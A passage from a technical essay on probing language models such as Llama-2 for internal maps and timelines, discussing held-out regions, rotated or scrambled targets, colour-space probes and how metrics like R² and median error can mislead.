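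Their method is a buffered design, which sets a minimum distance between training and test points. A blocked design divides the area into pieces and holds out one piece at a time. Holding out a country is a blocked design, and a fairly easy test for border towns. If France is held out, a probe tested on Strasbourg has still been trained on Kehl, just across the Rhine. A buffered design would exclude Kehl too, and by widening the buffer one could plot the probe's error against the distance to the nearest labelled place. Nobody seems to have published such a curve for Llama-2.

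Random splits also inflate scores for newer models of cities. *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark of urban data, found that random splits gave higher scores than held-out spatial blocks for most tasks and models, especially for densely sampled targets such as population.

Some statisticians object that blocking makes models look worse than they are. Wadoux and colleagues made that case in 2021, using a simulation that predicts forest biomass in the Amazon basin. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated and extended the simulation in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*. When the training points covered the area evenly, blocked splits overestimated the error, because the test points were farther from the training points than most places on the map were. When the training points were clustered, random splits underestimated the error. When the model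 had to predict a region with no training points, even blocked splits underestimated it. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing a split in which the test points are as far from the training points as the places where the model will be used.

Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, likewise argues that the purpose should determine the test. The purpose of probing Llama-2 for a map is to learn how the model arranges places, not to estimate a village's position from two known ones. The test should therefore stop the probe from learning that arrangement from labels. Linnenbrink and colleagues exclude this kind of explanatory work from their advice and say that it probably does require forced extrapolation. A random split is still the right test of the more modest claim that location can be decoded.

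### Leaving out a country or a century

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes, each with one block (a region or period) held out. They scored the probes by proximity error. For each tested name, this is the share of names whose predictions are closer to the tested name's true position than its own prediction is. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table compares the average error on blocks when they are held out with the average error on the same blocks under the ordinary split.

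| Block | 7B, ordinary | 7B, missing | 70B, ordinary | 70B, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country (world places) | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| State (US places) | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Borough (New York City) | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century (historical figures) | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade (songs, films and books) | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year (headlines) | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

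The error for a held-out country more than doubles but stays well below chance level. With the 70B model, the probe keeps 78% of its margin over chance for countries and 82% for US states. For New York boroughs it keeps only 28%, and with the 7B model 16%. New York has only five boroughs, so holding one out removes a large part of the city from the training data. But the drop also fits the evidence from spelling, where a regression on letters did about as well as the 70B probe. If the probe relies mostly on borough names, it should do poorly on a borough whose name never appeared in its labeled training data.

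Plots of the held-out countries and states show that the probe usually placed them in the right direction from the centre of the training data but in the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark again interpret this as the probe memorising the conversion from the model's coordinates into degrees.

The result does count against the simplest alternative, in which every country has a vector at right angles to all the others. A ridge probe gives no weight to a direction that none of its training vectors uses. Under that alternative, a probe trained without France would put all French places at one central point, and a probe trained without Peru would put all Peruvian places at about the same point, so the direction from the centre would carry no information about where the held-out country is.

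Partly shared vectors are enough to avoid this, however. If the vectors for French places have something in common with those for Belgian and Spanish places, the probe can learn from Belgium and Spain how that shared part relates to location. The part specific to France still gets no useful weight, which would explain why a prediction has the right direction but the wrong distance. Overlapping regional features would produce this result just as well as coordinates would.

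For dates, the same reasoning gives a clearer answer. If the model kept a separate, unrelated label for each century, the probe could not predict dates in a century missing from its training data, yet leaving one out barely changes the error. The vectors for people of one century must therefore overlap with those for people of neighboring centuries, in an order the probe can use. This is some evidence for a timeline, though an imprecise one, and the low correlations within centuries could not provide that evidence.

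### Leaving out a continent or an era

Barenholtz held out much larger parts of the data. The place tests left out one of five continents at a time, and the tests on people left out one of five periods with roughly equal numbers of deaths. Each R² is computed once over the predictions for all five held-out groups.

| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
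| Word2Vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2-7B, random split | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Barenholtz concludes that no representation generalises well. That is a fair summary, but zero is a demanding standard here. An R² of zero belongs to a predictor that always gives the mean of all the true values, including those of the missing group, which the probe never sees. A probe that learned nothing would give the mean of the groups it did see. With *G* groups of equal size that account for a share η² of the variance, this guess scores

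$$R^2_{\text{guess}} = \eta^2\left(1 - \left(\frac{G}{G-1}\right)^2\right)$$

which is −0.56 η² for five groups. If the five periods account for about 80% of the variance in year of death, the guess scores about −0.45. The continents differ in size, but a similar calculation with rough values for their typical coordinates gives about −0.35 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude.

For longitude, no set of vectors does much better than these guesses. For latitude, Llama-2 does slightly better, the entity vectors do clearly better, and GloVe does worse. For dates, every set of vectors does better than the guess, and Llama-2 does so by more than 0.6. So even word associations contain some order that carries over to unseen periods, and the language models contain more.

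The Americas account for most of the longitude error. They hold 31% of the places in this test, and Llama-2's median error for them is 152 degrees. A typical place there lies at about 85° W, so the probe puts it near 67° E, the longitude of Karachi. That is close to the mean longitude of the other four continents, roughly 60° E.

Holding out a continent is a much harsher test than holding out a country. When France is held out, the training data still include labelled neighbours on most sides, and these share many of its features. Without the Americas, the training data contain almost nothing west of the Atlantic, so the probe has to extrapolate far beyond the range it was trained on.

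The periods show the same contrast within one test. Barenholtz points out that the three middle periods have training data on both sides, while the earliest and latest require extrapolation. Llama-2's median error is 133, 108 and 97 years for the middle periods, close to the 101 years it gets with a random split. It is 509 years for deaths before 1151 and 337 for deaths after 1814. The 108-year error for 1386–1599 is weak evidence, because the average of the other periods happens to fall near that range. The 97-year error for 1600–1814 is more impressive, because the average of the other periods is more than 300 years too early. The single centuries that Gurnee and Tegmark hold out nearly all have neighbours on both sides, which is probably why leaving one out worsens the predictions so little.

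### A perfect globe can fail too

A large error on a missing continent seems to show that the model lacks a map, but a model with a flawless map could produce the same error. Suppose that it stores each place on the equator as a point on a circle, which is exactly how longitude works:

$$h(\theta) = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

A linear probe trained on six places at 0°, 30°, 60°, 90°, 120° and 150° E fits their longitude θ best with the rule 75 + 72 sin(θ − 75°). This rule is a weighted sum of the two stored numbers plus a constant, and it fits the training places with an R² of 0.99.

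| True longitude | Probe's answer |
|---|---|
| 0° | 5° E |
| 60° E | 56° E |
| 120° E | 126° E |
| 90° W (not in training) | 56° E |

The probe's longitude for New Orleans, which is at 90° W, is wrong by 146 degrees. Barenholtz found median errors of 142 to 153 degrees for the Americas. So we can't tell from the longitude errors whether the representations encode a perfect globe or none.

The error comes from treating longitude as a number on a straight line. A probe that had to predict the two circle coordinates would have placed New Orleans exactly. The equivalent for the whole earth is a point on a sphere, which Konkol and colleagues predicted from static vectors in 2017. Repeating the continent test with that target would take little effort. The probes might still fail, because latitude doesn't wrap around and they predict it badly too. With Europe held out, Llama-2's median latitude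 error is 34 degrees, which puts a typical European town at about 15° N, again close to the average of the other continents.

Earlier work on numbers had found similar failures. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained neural probes to read an integer's value from its vector, using 80% of the integers from −500 to 500. The probes did well on the remaining integers in that range but failed on integers outside it, out to ±2,000. With BERT, the predictions stayed near the highest training value, while with Word2Vec they fell as the true number rose. In another test, the researchers gave the probe the number's base-10 logarithm instead of a vector, which worked better than giving it the number itself. For numbers up to 9,999, the probe's root mean squared error was still about 275, even though the test numbers lay within the training range. Since the input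 already contained the answer, a bad score can come entirely from the probe.

The test needs a positive control, a model known to have a map. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built one by training small transformers on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The cities appeared only as arbitrary codes, and the models never saw a coordinate. Park then invented Atlantis, a group of 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, and trained a linear probe on 4,000 other cities.

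When Atlantis had been part of the model's training from the start, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others, although it had no labelled place in the region. A linear probe can thus cross a large gap if the model keeps all places in one common arrangement. (Atlantis has cities on both sides, so this is easier than adding a continent at the edge.)

When Park added Atlantis later by further training, the probe placed the new cities fairly well as long as that training included no distance questions. If it did include them, the probe's errors were nearly ten times larger, and the model often failed to use what it had learned about Atlantis in other kinds of question. Park suggests that training on distances made the model store the new cities away from its existing map. The difference between the good and bad cases looked slight on a flat map if the probe's training data included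 some Atlantis cities, so a random split would have hidden the problem.

A map would have helped Park's models with every question, since all the questions were about geometry, whereas Llama-2's training text rarely requires one. Still, the control shows that holding out a region is a useful test when the target suits the representation, and that failure can come from the model as well as the probe.

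### Lakes, novels and airport buildings

Holding out one type of entity, instead of a region, tests whether a model represents location the same way across types. A model might use one direction for the latitude of cities and an unrelated one for the latitude of lakes, and a probe could add the two. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one type at a time, except for types that made up most of a dataset.

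| Dataset | Proximity error, 70B, ordinary | Type missing |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The loss is small for places and people, so the types must share most of the information the probe uses. The loss is much larger for songs, films and books, but the predictions are still in nearly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the probe shifts all its predictions for a type earlier or later because the types are unevenly spread over time.

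This result rules out separate maps for cities and lakes, but it doesn't show whether the representations encode coordinates or only country labels. A French lake and a French city share whatever marks them as French, so a probe that uses only country information would pass the test. It also leaves towns near the lake in the training data.

Splits can also leak information for reasons other than distance. New York University and LaGuardia airport each appear in the data as several buildings, and a probe trained on one building could locate the others from the shared name. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all the buildings in each complex on the same side of the split, and did the same with works by the same author or musician.

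They describe no such grouping for world places. It would matter most for names that include a state or province, because "Iowa's Dallas County" can be in the test data while other names beginning with "Iowa's" are in training. Godey and colleagues followed the same procedure in their study of model size, and Barenholtz used the original split for the main comparisons. Keeping all names with the same state or province on one side of the split would show how much of the 0.88 depends on this overlap.

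### Autocorrelation in single neurons

Researchers can also use Moran's I instead of training a probe to predict coordinates. They map one neuron's activation for each place and measure whether nearby places have similar values. This method needs no training labels, so it can't learn geography from them.

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, measured spatial autocorrelation in Mistral-7B's neuron activations for about 20,000 places in Britain and Northern Ireland, Italy, and four north-eastern US states. Of the 12,288 neurons in three layers, 1,841 (15%) had a significant Moran's I of at least 0.3. Many responded to several unrelated areas. One had high values for both New York State and Northern Ireland, and its values rose steadily from northern to southern Italy.

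They then trained a sparse autoencoder to break the middle layer's activations into 32,768 simpler features. Of these, 99.5% were zero for every place. Of the rest, 67 passed the same threshold, which is over 40%. One of the 67 picked out southern Italy as a whole.

The problem is that De Sabbata and colleagues gave the model each place with its province, state or country to avoid ambiguity, as in "Verona, New Jersey", and averaged the activations over all the tokens. All places in a province therefore share part of their input. If a neuron responded only to the province's name, with a random value for each province, its Moran's I would be about equal to the share of neighbouring pairs that lie in the same province. Italy has roughly 90 places per province in these data, so that share must be well above 0.3, and a neuron that encodes no geographical knowledge would pass that threshold.

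The feature for southern Italy is better evidence, because no prompt mentioned the south. It shows that the model represents the names of southern provinces similarly. That similarity could come from word associations, and it requires knowledge of about a hundred provinces rather than ten thousand towns. Subtracting each province's mean activation before computing Moran's I would show whether any spatial pattern remains within provinces.

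A similar caution applies to *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which tunes language models on locations, clusters their hidden states and plots the clusters on a map of Los Angeles. The clusters formed connected regions in models that received locations as continuous codes, but not in a model that received coordinates as text. Both kinds of input state the location, so the maps show how well a model preserves a position it has been given, whereas Llama-2 has to supply the position from a name.

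## Would a rotated or scrambled world fit as well?

Besides holding out a region, researchers can keep the place names and give each one false coordinates. If they rotate a flat map by 90 degrees, every town gets a new position, but Paris is still closer to Brussels than to Rome. If they assign the positions at random, those relations are lost too. A model that has learned how places lie relative to one another should be able to adapt to the rotated world but not to the random one, and memorised coordinates would not help with either.

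### GPT-3 in a rotated world

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, give the example of someone lost in the woods. If a companion points east and calls it "north", the lost person will readily conclude that west is "south". They tested whether language models can do something similar, using models that are now old: four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion.

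They put solved examples in the prompt and recorded the model's answer to a new case, without fitting a probe. For words about space, each case was a text grid of zeros with a single 1, with one to eight rows and columns. For example, a 1 in the top right corner stood for "northeast". They used six spatial terms (left, right, up, down, top and bottom), eight compass directions, and 367 colour names paired with RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue.

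For the rotated worlds, they turned the compass directions and the colour space by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and averaged the results. For the spatial terms, which come in pairs such as left and right, they swapped the members of each pair. In the random world, they assigned names to positions at random.

In the easier task, the 20 examples covered all the words and only the grid was new. In the harder task, some words never appeared in the examples. The examples might include north, east and northeast, and GPT-3 would then have to name south, west and southwest. For colours, the prompt had the six primary and secondary colours plus 57 others from one neighbourhood of the colour space. The table gives the percentage of GPT-3's first answers that were correct.

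| Task | Original | Rotated | Random | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grids, spatial terms | 45 | 44 | 16 | 16 |
| New grids, directions | 43 | 46 | 18 | 13 |
| Withheld spatial terms | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Withheld directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Withheld colours, examples from one neighbourhood | 23 | 21 | 11 | under 1 |
| Withheld colours, examples from everywhere | 42 | 41 | 14 | under 1 |

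GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the original, and better than in the random one. The GPT-2 models scored close to chance on the grids. Patel and Pavlick conclude that simple memorisation can't explain GPT-3's scores, and that what it learns from text might have nearly the same structure as the real domain. Two philosophical papers, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) and *Representation in large language models* (2025), interpret the colour results similarly.

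The results for new grids are weak evidence of structure, because all the words are in the prompt and a model could copy the label of the most similar example. This would work equally well if the directions had invented names.

The withheld directions are a better test, but GPT-3 may have learned only to answer an unfamiliar position with an unfamiliar word. With three of the eight directions in the prompt, a random choice among the other five is right 20% of the time. This strategy works in a rotated world but not in a random one, where familiar and unfamiliar positions are mixed together. The fair baseline for GPT-3's 30% may therefore be 20% instead of 8%.

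Patel and Pavlick also counted GPT-3 as correct if the right answer was among its top three. That raised its scores on withheld spatial terms and directions to between 60% and 65%, but they still allowed only one guess in their guessing baseline. Three different random guesses would include the right answer 50% of the time for the six spatial terms and 38% of the time for the eight directions.

In another test, the prompt showed only north, south, east and west, and GPT-3 had to name the directions in between. It scored 12% in the original world, 11% in the rotated ones and 10% in the random one. If it had treated the directions as coordinates, it should have been able to combine north and east to get northeast.

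The colour results are more convincing. The scoring is lenient, because "red" counts as correct for "deep tuscan red", but when Patel and Pavlick required the exact name, GPT-3 still scored 19% in the original world and 20% in the rotated ones. Its answers were on average 96 units from the true colour in RGB space, compared with 175 for a random colour name. Without examples, it named only 7.3% of the codes correctly, so it had few memorised pairs that rotating the colours could make wrong.

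### Newer models with a turned compass

No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the experiment on newer models. The closest test is in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which told the models how the compass had changed instead of giving examples. The models then had to turn a description that used compass directions into coordinates for three objects. The table gives the percentage of cases in which models reasoning step by step put all three objects in the right place.

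| Model | Usual compass | North–south swap | East–west swap | 90° | 180° | 270° | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98 | 71 | 23 | 24 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 66 | 36 | 27 | 29 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude 1.3 | 85 | 50 | 71 | 30 | 49 | 11 | 39 |
| PaLM-2 | 84 | 95 | 80 | 38 | 91 | 38 | 54 |

GPT-4 could always state the new directions when asked, so misreading the instructions doesn't explain why it often failed to apply them. It didn't reliably do better with rotated directions than with randomly arranged ones. Swapping north and south reduced its performance the least, and Wu and colleagues suggest this is because some plotting software has a vertical axis that points down.

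These results don't contradict those for GPT-3, because the tasks are different. Once the prompt gives all four directions, a model can look them up one at a time, and a random arrangement is no harder to look up than a rotated one. But the results suggest another reason why rotation hurt GPT-3's performance so little. GPT-4 was the best model with the usual compass, and its performance dropped the most when the compass changed. GPT-3 was right less than half the time in the original world, so it may not have had a strong habit of using the usual directions.

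In a related test, *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) asked four models spatial questions directly and also found that they had difficulty with rotation. GPT-4o passed 1.9% of the rotation questions in English, Gemini-2.5-Flash passed 8.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash passed none. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model that reasons at length could calculate the rotation, so a high score would no longer show much about how its vectors are arranged.

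### Why a probe can't detect a rotation

A rotated target is useless as a control for a linear probe. Let *A* hold the hidden states and *Y* the true coordinates, one row per place, both measured from their averages. Rotating the map multiplies *Y* on the right by a 2 × 2 rotation matrix *Q*. The ridge probe for the rotated map is then

$$\hat{W}_Q = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top YQ = \hat{W}Q$$

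and its errors are

$$YQ - A\hat{W}_Q = (Y - A\hat{W})\,Q$$

Rotating the map turns the refitted probe's errors through the same angle but doesn't change their lengths, so each prediction is off by the same distance as before. This holds for GloVe, Llama-2 and random vectors, for training and held-out names, and for ten labels or 30,000. The separate scores for latitude and longitude can change because the rotation mixes the two, but the total error stays the same.

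Rotation is informative for GPT-3 because a language model may already have learned true pairs of names and positions before it is given the examples in the prompt. A probe learns every position only from its labels, whether they are true or rotated.

A full permutation reorders the rows of *Y* instead of mixing its columns. With *P* as the permutation matrix, the probe becomes

$$\hat{W}_P = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top PY$$

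The product $A^\top PY$ pairs each place's vector with another place's coordinates, and it averages zero over random permutations. On these scrambled coordinates, the probe can do little better than predict the mean, as it did with the shuffled labels used to test its capacity. The true map will therefore fit better than a scrambled one if the vectors have any linear relation to location, even if they only distinguish Europe from Asia.

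*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses different controls for different claims. It shuffles labels to test whether a property can be decoded at all. It shuffles the dimensions of the vectors separately within each condition to test whether a decoder trained under some conditions works under others. The second shuffle keeps the structure inside each condition but breaks any code that the conditions share. A study of places could apply the same control by shuffling the dimensions separately for each country.

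### Shuffled colours

The difference between these controls affects how to interpret the best-known study of colour in text-only models. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used a dataset in which each of 330 colour chips was named 51 times. They kept the 18 most common terms, from "red" to "aqua". Their target was CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. They averaged each term's vector over 366 simple sentences about coloured objects.

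Their first method, representational similarity analysis, has no fitted weights. It ranks all 153 pairs of terms by how similar their vectors are and again by how similar their average colours are, then compares the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons that agree minus the share that disagree. A τ of 0.24 means that about 62% agree, ignoring ties. As a control, they shuffled the average colours among the terms.

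The second method is a penalised linear probe that predicts a chip's position in CIELAB. As a control, the researchers shuffled the chips' positions ten times, and they reported the probe's selectivity. The table gives the best layer for each language model.

| Vectors | τ | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, large | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| ELECTRA, large | 0.23 | 0.78 |
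| Four smaller BERT models | 0.08–0.16 | 0.73–0.74 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Word co-occurrence (PMI) | 0.11–0.17 | 0.70–0.72 |

When the colours were shuffled, no τ was statistically significant. Abdou and colleagues conclude that the vectors partly share the structure of colour space, and that the probe succeeds because of the vectors, not memorisation.

The τ values support the first conclusion, though the match is modest and fastText's static vectors do as well as the language models. Choosing the best layer also inflates the models' scores. With bare colour words instead of sentences, RoBERTa reached 0.33 at its best layer but averaged only 0.02. The agreement came mostly from broad groups, such as violet with purple, lavender and pink, rather than from a consistent order within them. *From task structures to world models* (2023) calls the weak match "telling" because colour space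 is simple and text presumably discusses colour often, but it expects larger models to do better.

The selectivity scores are much higher, but they are poor evidence about the language models, because of how the chips get their vectors. A chip has no name of its own, so its vector is a weighted average of the vectors for the terms people gave it. If $p_{ct}$ is the share of people who called chip *c* by term *t*, and $v_t$ is the term's vector, the chip's vector is

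$$x_c = \sum_t p_{ct}\,v_t$$

With hundreds of dimensions and only 18 terms, a linear probe can usually find weights that turn each $v_t$ into any colour $m_t$. Its prediction is then

$$x_cW = \sum_t p_{ct}\,m_t$$

and the term vectors have dropped out. Swapping the vectors for "red" and "turquoise" would make no difference, apart from the effect of the penalty. Random vectors for all 18 terms should do nearly as well.

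The information comes from the people who looked at the chips. If 30 of them call a chip blue and 21 call it green, its colour probably lies between average blue and average green. Shuffling the chips destroys that information too, so the control can't show where it came from. Shuffling colours among the terms in the first method avoids this problem because that method has no weights to adjust to the new arrangement. So the evidence that models learn colour structure from text alone is the τ of about 0.2, not the selectivity of more than 0.7.

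### Countries that swap places

Moving whole countries, the control suggested earlier for places, falls between a rotation, which a probe can't detect, and a full permutation, which nearly any signal beats. France might go to Peru's position and Peru to Mongolia's, while each country keeps its internal layout, so that Lille is still north of Lyon. Let $c_g$ be the centre of country *g* and $e_i$ the offset of place *i* from the centre of its own country. The true and swapped positions are

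$$y_i = c_{g(i)} + e_i, \qquad y_i^{\text{swap}} = c_{\pi(g(i))} + e_i$$

where π is a random reordering of the countries. Under a random split, the probe sees labelled places from nearly every country in its new position.

If the hidden states contain only orthogonal country labels, the probe's error for each place is the same offset $e_i$ in both worlds. The R² is also the same if every country has the same number of places. Otherwise it changes somewhat because the total variance changes.

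In an invented example, four countries are centred at latitudes 0, 10, 20 and 30. Half the towns in each lie 2 degrees north of the centre and half lie 2 degrees south. The swap moves the centres to 20, 0, 30 and 10. The variance in latitude is 125 between countries and 4 within them, both before and after the swap.

| What the vectors contain | R², true world | R², swapped world |
|---|---|---|
| Country labels only | 0.97 | 0.97 |
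| Exact latitude only | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A probe given only country labels fits the swapped world as well as the true one. A probe given only latitude fails after the swap because no straight line can turn the old order of the countries into the new one. A probe given both can use the labels to subtract each country's old centre and add the new one, so it succeeds in both worlds even though its inputs include a perfect map of the true one.

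A large drop would therefore be evidence that the vectors reflect where countries lie, but the absence of a drop wouldn't rule out a map. A drop also wouldn't show that the model has more than word associations. Suppose a model stores only country labels but sometimes mistakes a Belgian town for a Dutch one. In the true world, that mistake adds little to the probe's error, but after the swap it might put the town on another continent. GloVe would probably show a drop for similar reasons, so researchers should compare its drop with Llama-2's.

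No published study seems to have run this control. Barenholtz comes closest, with the country oracle, the removal of country means, and the static vectors shuffled among the names, but none of these changes the target. The experiment would take little compute, because it can reuse the hidden states and only needs to refit the probe. The swapped score could then replace the spelling floor in Garg's formula. For example, if Llama-2-7B scored 0.80 after the swap, its score of 0.88 on the original target would cover 40% of the remaining distance to 1.

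Giving the probe fewer labels would make the control more sensitive. A probe trained on thousands of labelled places can learn almost any arrangement of countries, but with only one or two places per country it has to rely on the strongest patterns in the vectors. Removing all of a country's labels gives the held-out test that Gurnee and Tegmark ran. After a random swap, a probe could place the held-out country in the right direction only by luck.

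The same control would work for dates, with whole centuries swapped, but Barenholtz's measurements suggest that the result would differ. Country labels account for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the hidden states for places, while century labels account for less than 4% for historical figures. A ridge probe should therefore learn new positions for countries fairly easily, but a new order for centuries would be much harder to learn. If so, the drop in fit would be larger for dates, partly because the century signal is weak and not only because the model has a better timeline.

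## Which measures make the map look better than it is?

Most comparisons so far between language models, static vectors and simple baselines have used R². A different measure can change which of two models seems to have the better map. Any measure can also mislead if researchers pick the best of many layers or count neighbouring towns as independent evidence.

### R² depends on the spread of the sample

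Rearranging the definition of R² gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses:

$$\text{RMSE} = \mathrm{SD}(y)\,\sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

Llama-2-70B has an R² of 0.91 on world places. If the places' longitudes have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, which is about right for a worldwide sample, the RMSE for longitude is 70 × √0.09, or 21 degrees. That is about the difference in longitude between Paris and Lviv.

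The next table repeats the calculation for all three of Gurnee and Tegmark's place datasets. The spreads are rough assumptions, and the calculation uses the published R², an average over latitude and longitude, in place of an R² for longitude alone. Distances are for 40° north, where a degree of longitude is about 85 km.

| Dataset | R², 70B | Assumed spread of longitude | RMSE | RMSE of guessing the mean |
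|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.91 | 70° | 1,800 km | 6,000 km |
| United States | 0.86 | 15° | 470 km | 1,300 km |
| New York City | 0.36 | 0.09° | 6 km | 8 km |

The probe's R² is highest for the world and lowest for New York, but its error in kilometres is also largest for the world and smallest for New York. The 6 km error for New York is unimpressive because always guessing the middle of the city gives an error of 8 km. Errors in kilometres therefore also need a reference for comparison. A constant guess is a better reference than the shuffled probe that Liétard and colleagues used to calculate error reduction, because the shuffled probe's error grows as the probe overfits.

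R² is uninformative when the true values vary very little, which is why Barenholtz doesn't report it for individual held-out continents. If all the true values are the same, the formula divides by zero. The widely used scikit-learn function *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* then returns 1 by default if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they aren't, according to its manual page. An average of R² over many small countries could include these substituted scores.

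### Correlation and clusters

Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how closely predictions follow a straight line when plotted against the true values. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on any upward-sloping line, even when the predictions are wrong. Li (2017), in *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data*, shows this with simulated predictions. When Li shrank perfect predictions to 60% of their true distance from the mean, *r* stayed at 1 but the variance explained fell to 84%. At 30% of the distance, it fell to 51%. Shrinking the predictions towards zero instead, which also moved their average, reduced the variance explained to 33% at the 60% level and −106% at the 30% level.

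Squaring *r* doesn't solve this, and it also hides failure, because a square can't be negative. A probe whose predictions ran backwards with *r* = −0.5 would score 0.25, the same as a probe with *r* = 0.5. Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux (2020), in *Establishment of Best Practices for Evidence for Prediction*, therefore recommend computing R² from the sums of squares and not from the correlation. Barenholtz computed it this way; otherwise the negative scores for held-out continents would not have been visible.

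*A Review and Tutorial of Machine Learning Methods*, a guide to predicting traits from the microbiome, however, recommends correlation because a simple rescaling can correct predictions that are too high, too low or too compressed. The argument is also reasonable for maps, since there is no reason to expect a language model to store longitude in degrees, and converting its scale takes only two numbers per coordinate. Correlation suits the claim that the vectors put places in the right order, but R² is the better measure if the claim is that a probe can read off where they are.

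Neither measure shows whether nearby places are in the right order. For example, predictions for four towns in western Europe and four in East Asia could put every town in the right region but jumble the towns within each region.

| Region | True longitudes | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0, 5, 10, 15 | 10, 0, 15, 5 |
| East Asia | 120, 125, 130, 135 | 130, 120, 135, 125 |

The high scores over all eight towns (*r* = 0.99, R² = 0.98) come from the distance between the two regions. Within each region, *r* is exactly 0. If we move the second group and its predictions 100 degrees west, so that the towns lie between 20° and 35° E, every error stays the same, but *r* falls to 0.76 and R² to 0.52.

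Spearman's correlation uses ranks in place of values, so the width of that gap no longer matters. It is 0.76 in both versions. But it also becomes very high when there are more groups. With *k* groups of equal size in the right order, and random order inside each, it is approximately

$$\rho \approx 1 - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

A probe that could only sort places into large groups by longitude would have a rank correlation of 0.75 with two groups, 0.96 with five and 0.99 with ten. Only a correlation within groups, like the one Barenholtz computed for countries and centuries, would show that the probe can't order the places inside each group.

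### The same R² with half the error

Barenholtz scored the static entity vectors from Wikipedia and the hidden states of Pythia-2.8B on the same 5,984 places. Their R² values are nearly the same, but their median errors are very different.

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
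| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

R² and median error can disagree this much because R² squares the errors. Suppose one probe misses each of ten places by 20 degrees, and another misses nine of them by 5 degrees and the tenth by 61. The squared errors add up to about 4,000 in both cases, so R² is nearly the same, but the median error is 20 degrees for the first probe and 5 for the second.

Pythia's errors must be more like the second probe's. This may be because Pythia, unlike the entity vectors, can mistake one place for another, which may put the prediction on the wrong continent. Llama-2-7B shows the same pattern. Under a random split, its R² for longitude is 0.89 and its median error is 8 degrees. If the standard deviation of longitude is 70 degrees, that R² implies an RMSE of about 23 degrees, and bell-shaped errors with that RMSE would have a median of about 16 degrees. Most of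 Llama's errors are therefore smaller than the R² suggests, and a minority are much larger.

The entity vectors match Pythia on R² for coordinates, but Pythia's typical prediction is about twice as close to the true location, which qualifies Barenholtz's conclusion that the two perform equally well. For historical figures, the entity vectors also come close to Llama-2 on R² (0.80 against 0.82), but their median error is 109 years, compared with 84 for Llama-2.

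Pythia's correlations within countries are 0.21 for latitude and 0.13 for longitude, against 0.25 and 0.11 for the entity vectors, so they don't show its advantage. These correlations give large misses extra weight, so a town that the probe puts on another continent can outweigh many that it places well. They probably understate how well the language models order most places within a country. Rank correlations within countries would be less sensitive to such misses.

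In *Establishment of best practices for evidence for prediction*, Poldrack and colleagues prefer the median absolute error for regressions. The median ignores how large the errors above it are, so a probe could put 49% of places on the wrong continent and still have a small median error. The mean error in kilometres counts those misses without squaring them. In the example with ten places, the mean error would be 20 degrees for the first probe and about 11 for the second. Reporting the median with the 90th percentile, which one error in ten exceeds, would show both the typical error and the bad cases.

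### Longitude is not a straight line

A degree of longitude is 111 km at the equator but 56 km at 60° north, so an R² for longitude gives an error in Norway the same weight as an error at the equator that covers twice the distance.

The regression also treats longitudes of 180 degrees east and 180 degrees west as opposite ends of a scale, although they are the same meridian. With Oceania held out, Pythia's median longitude error was 181 degrees, even though no two meridians are more than 180 degrees apart.

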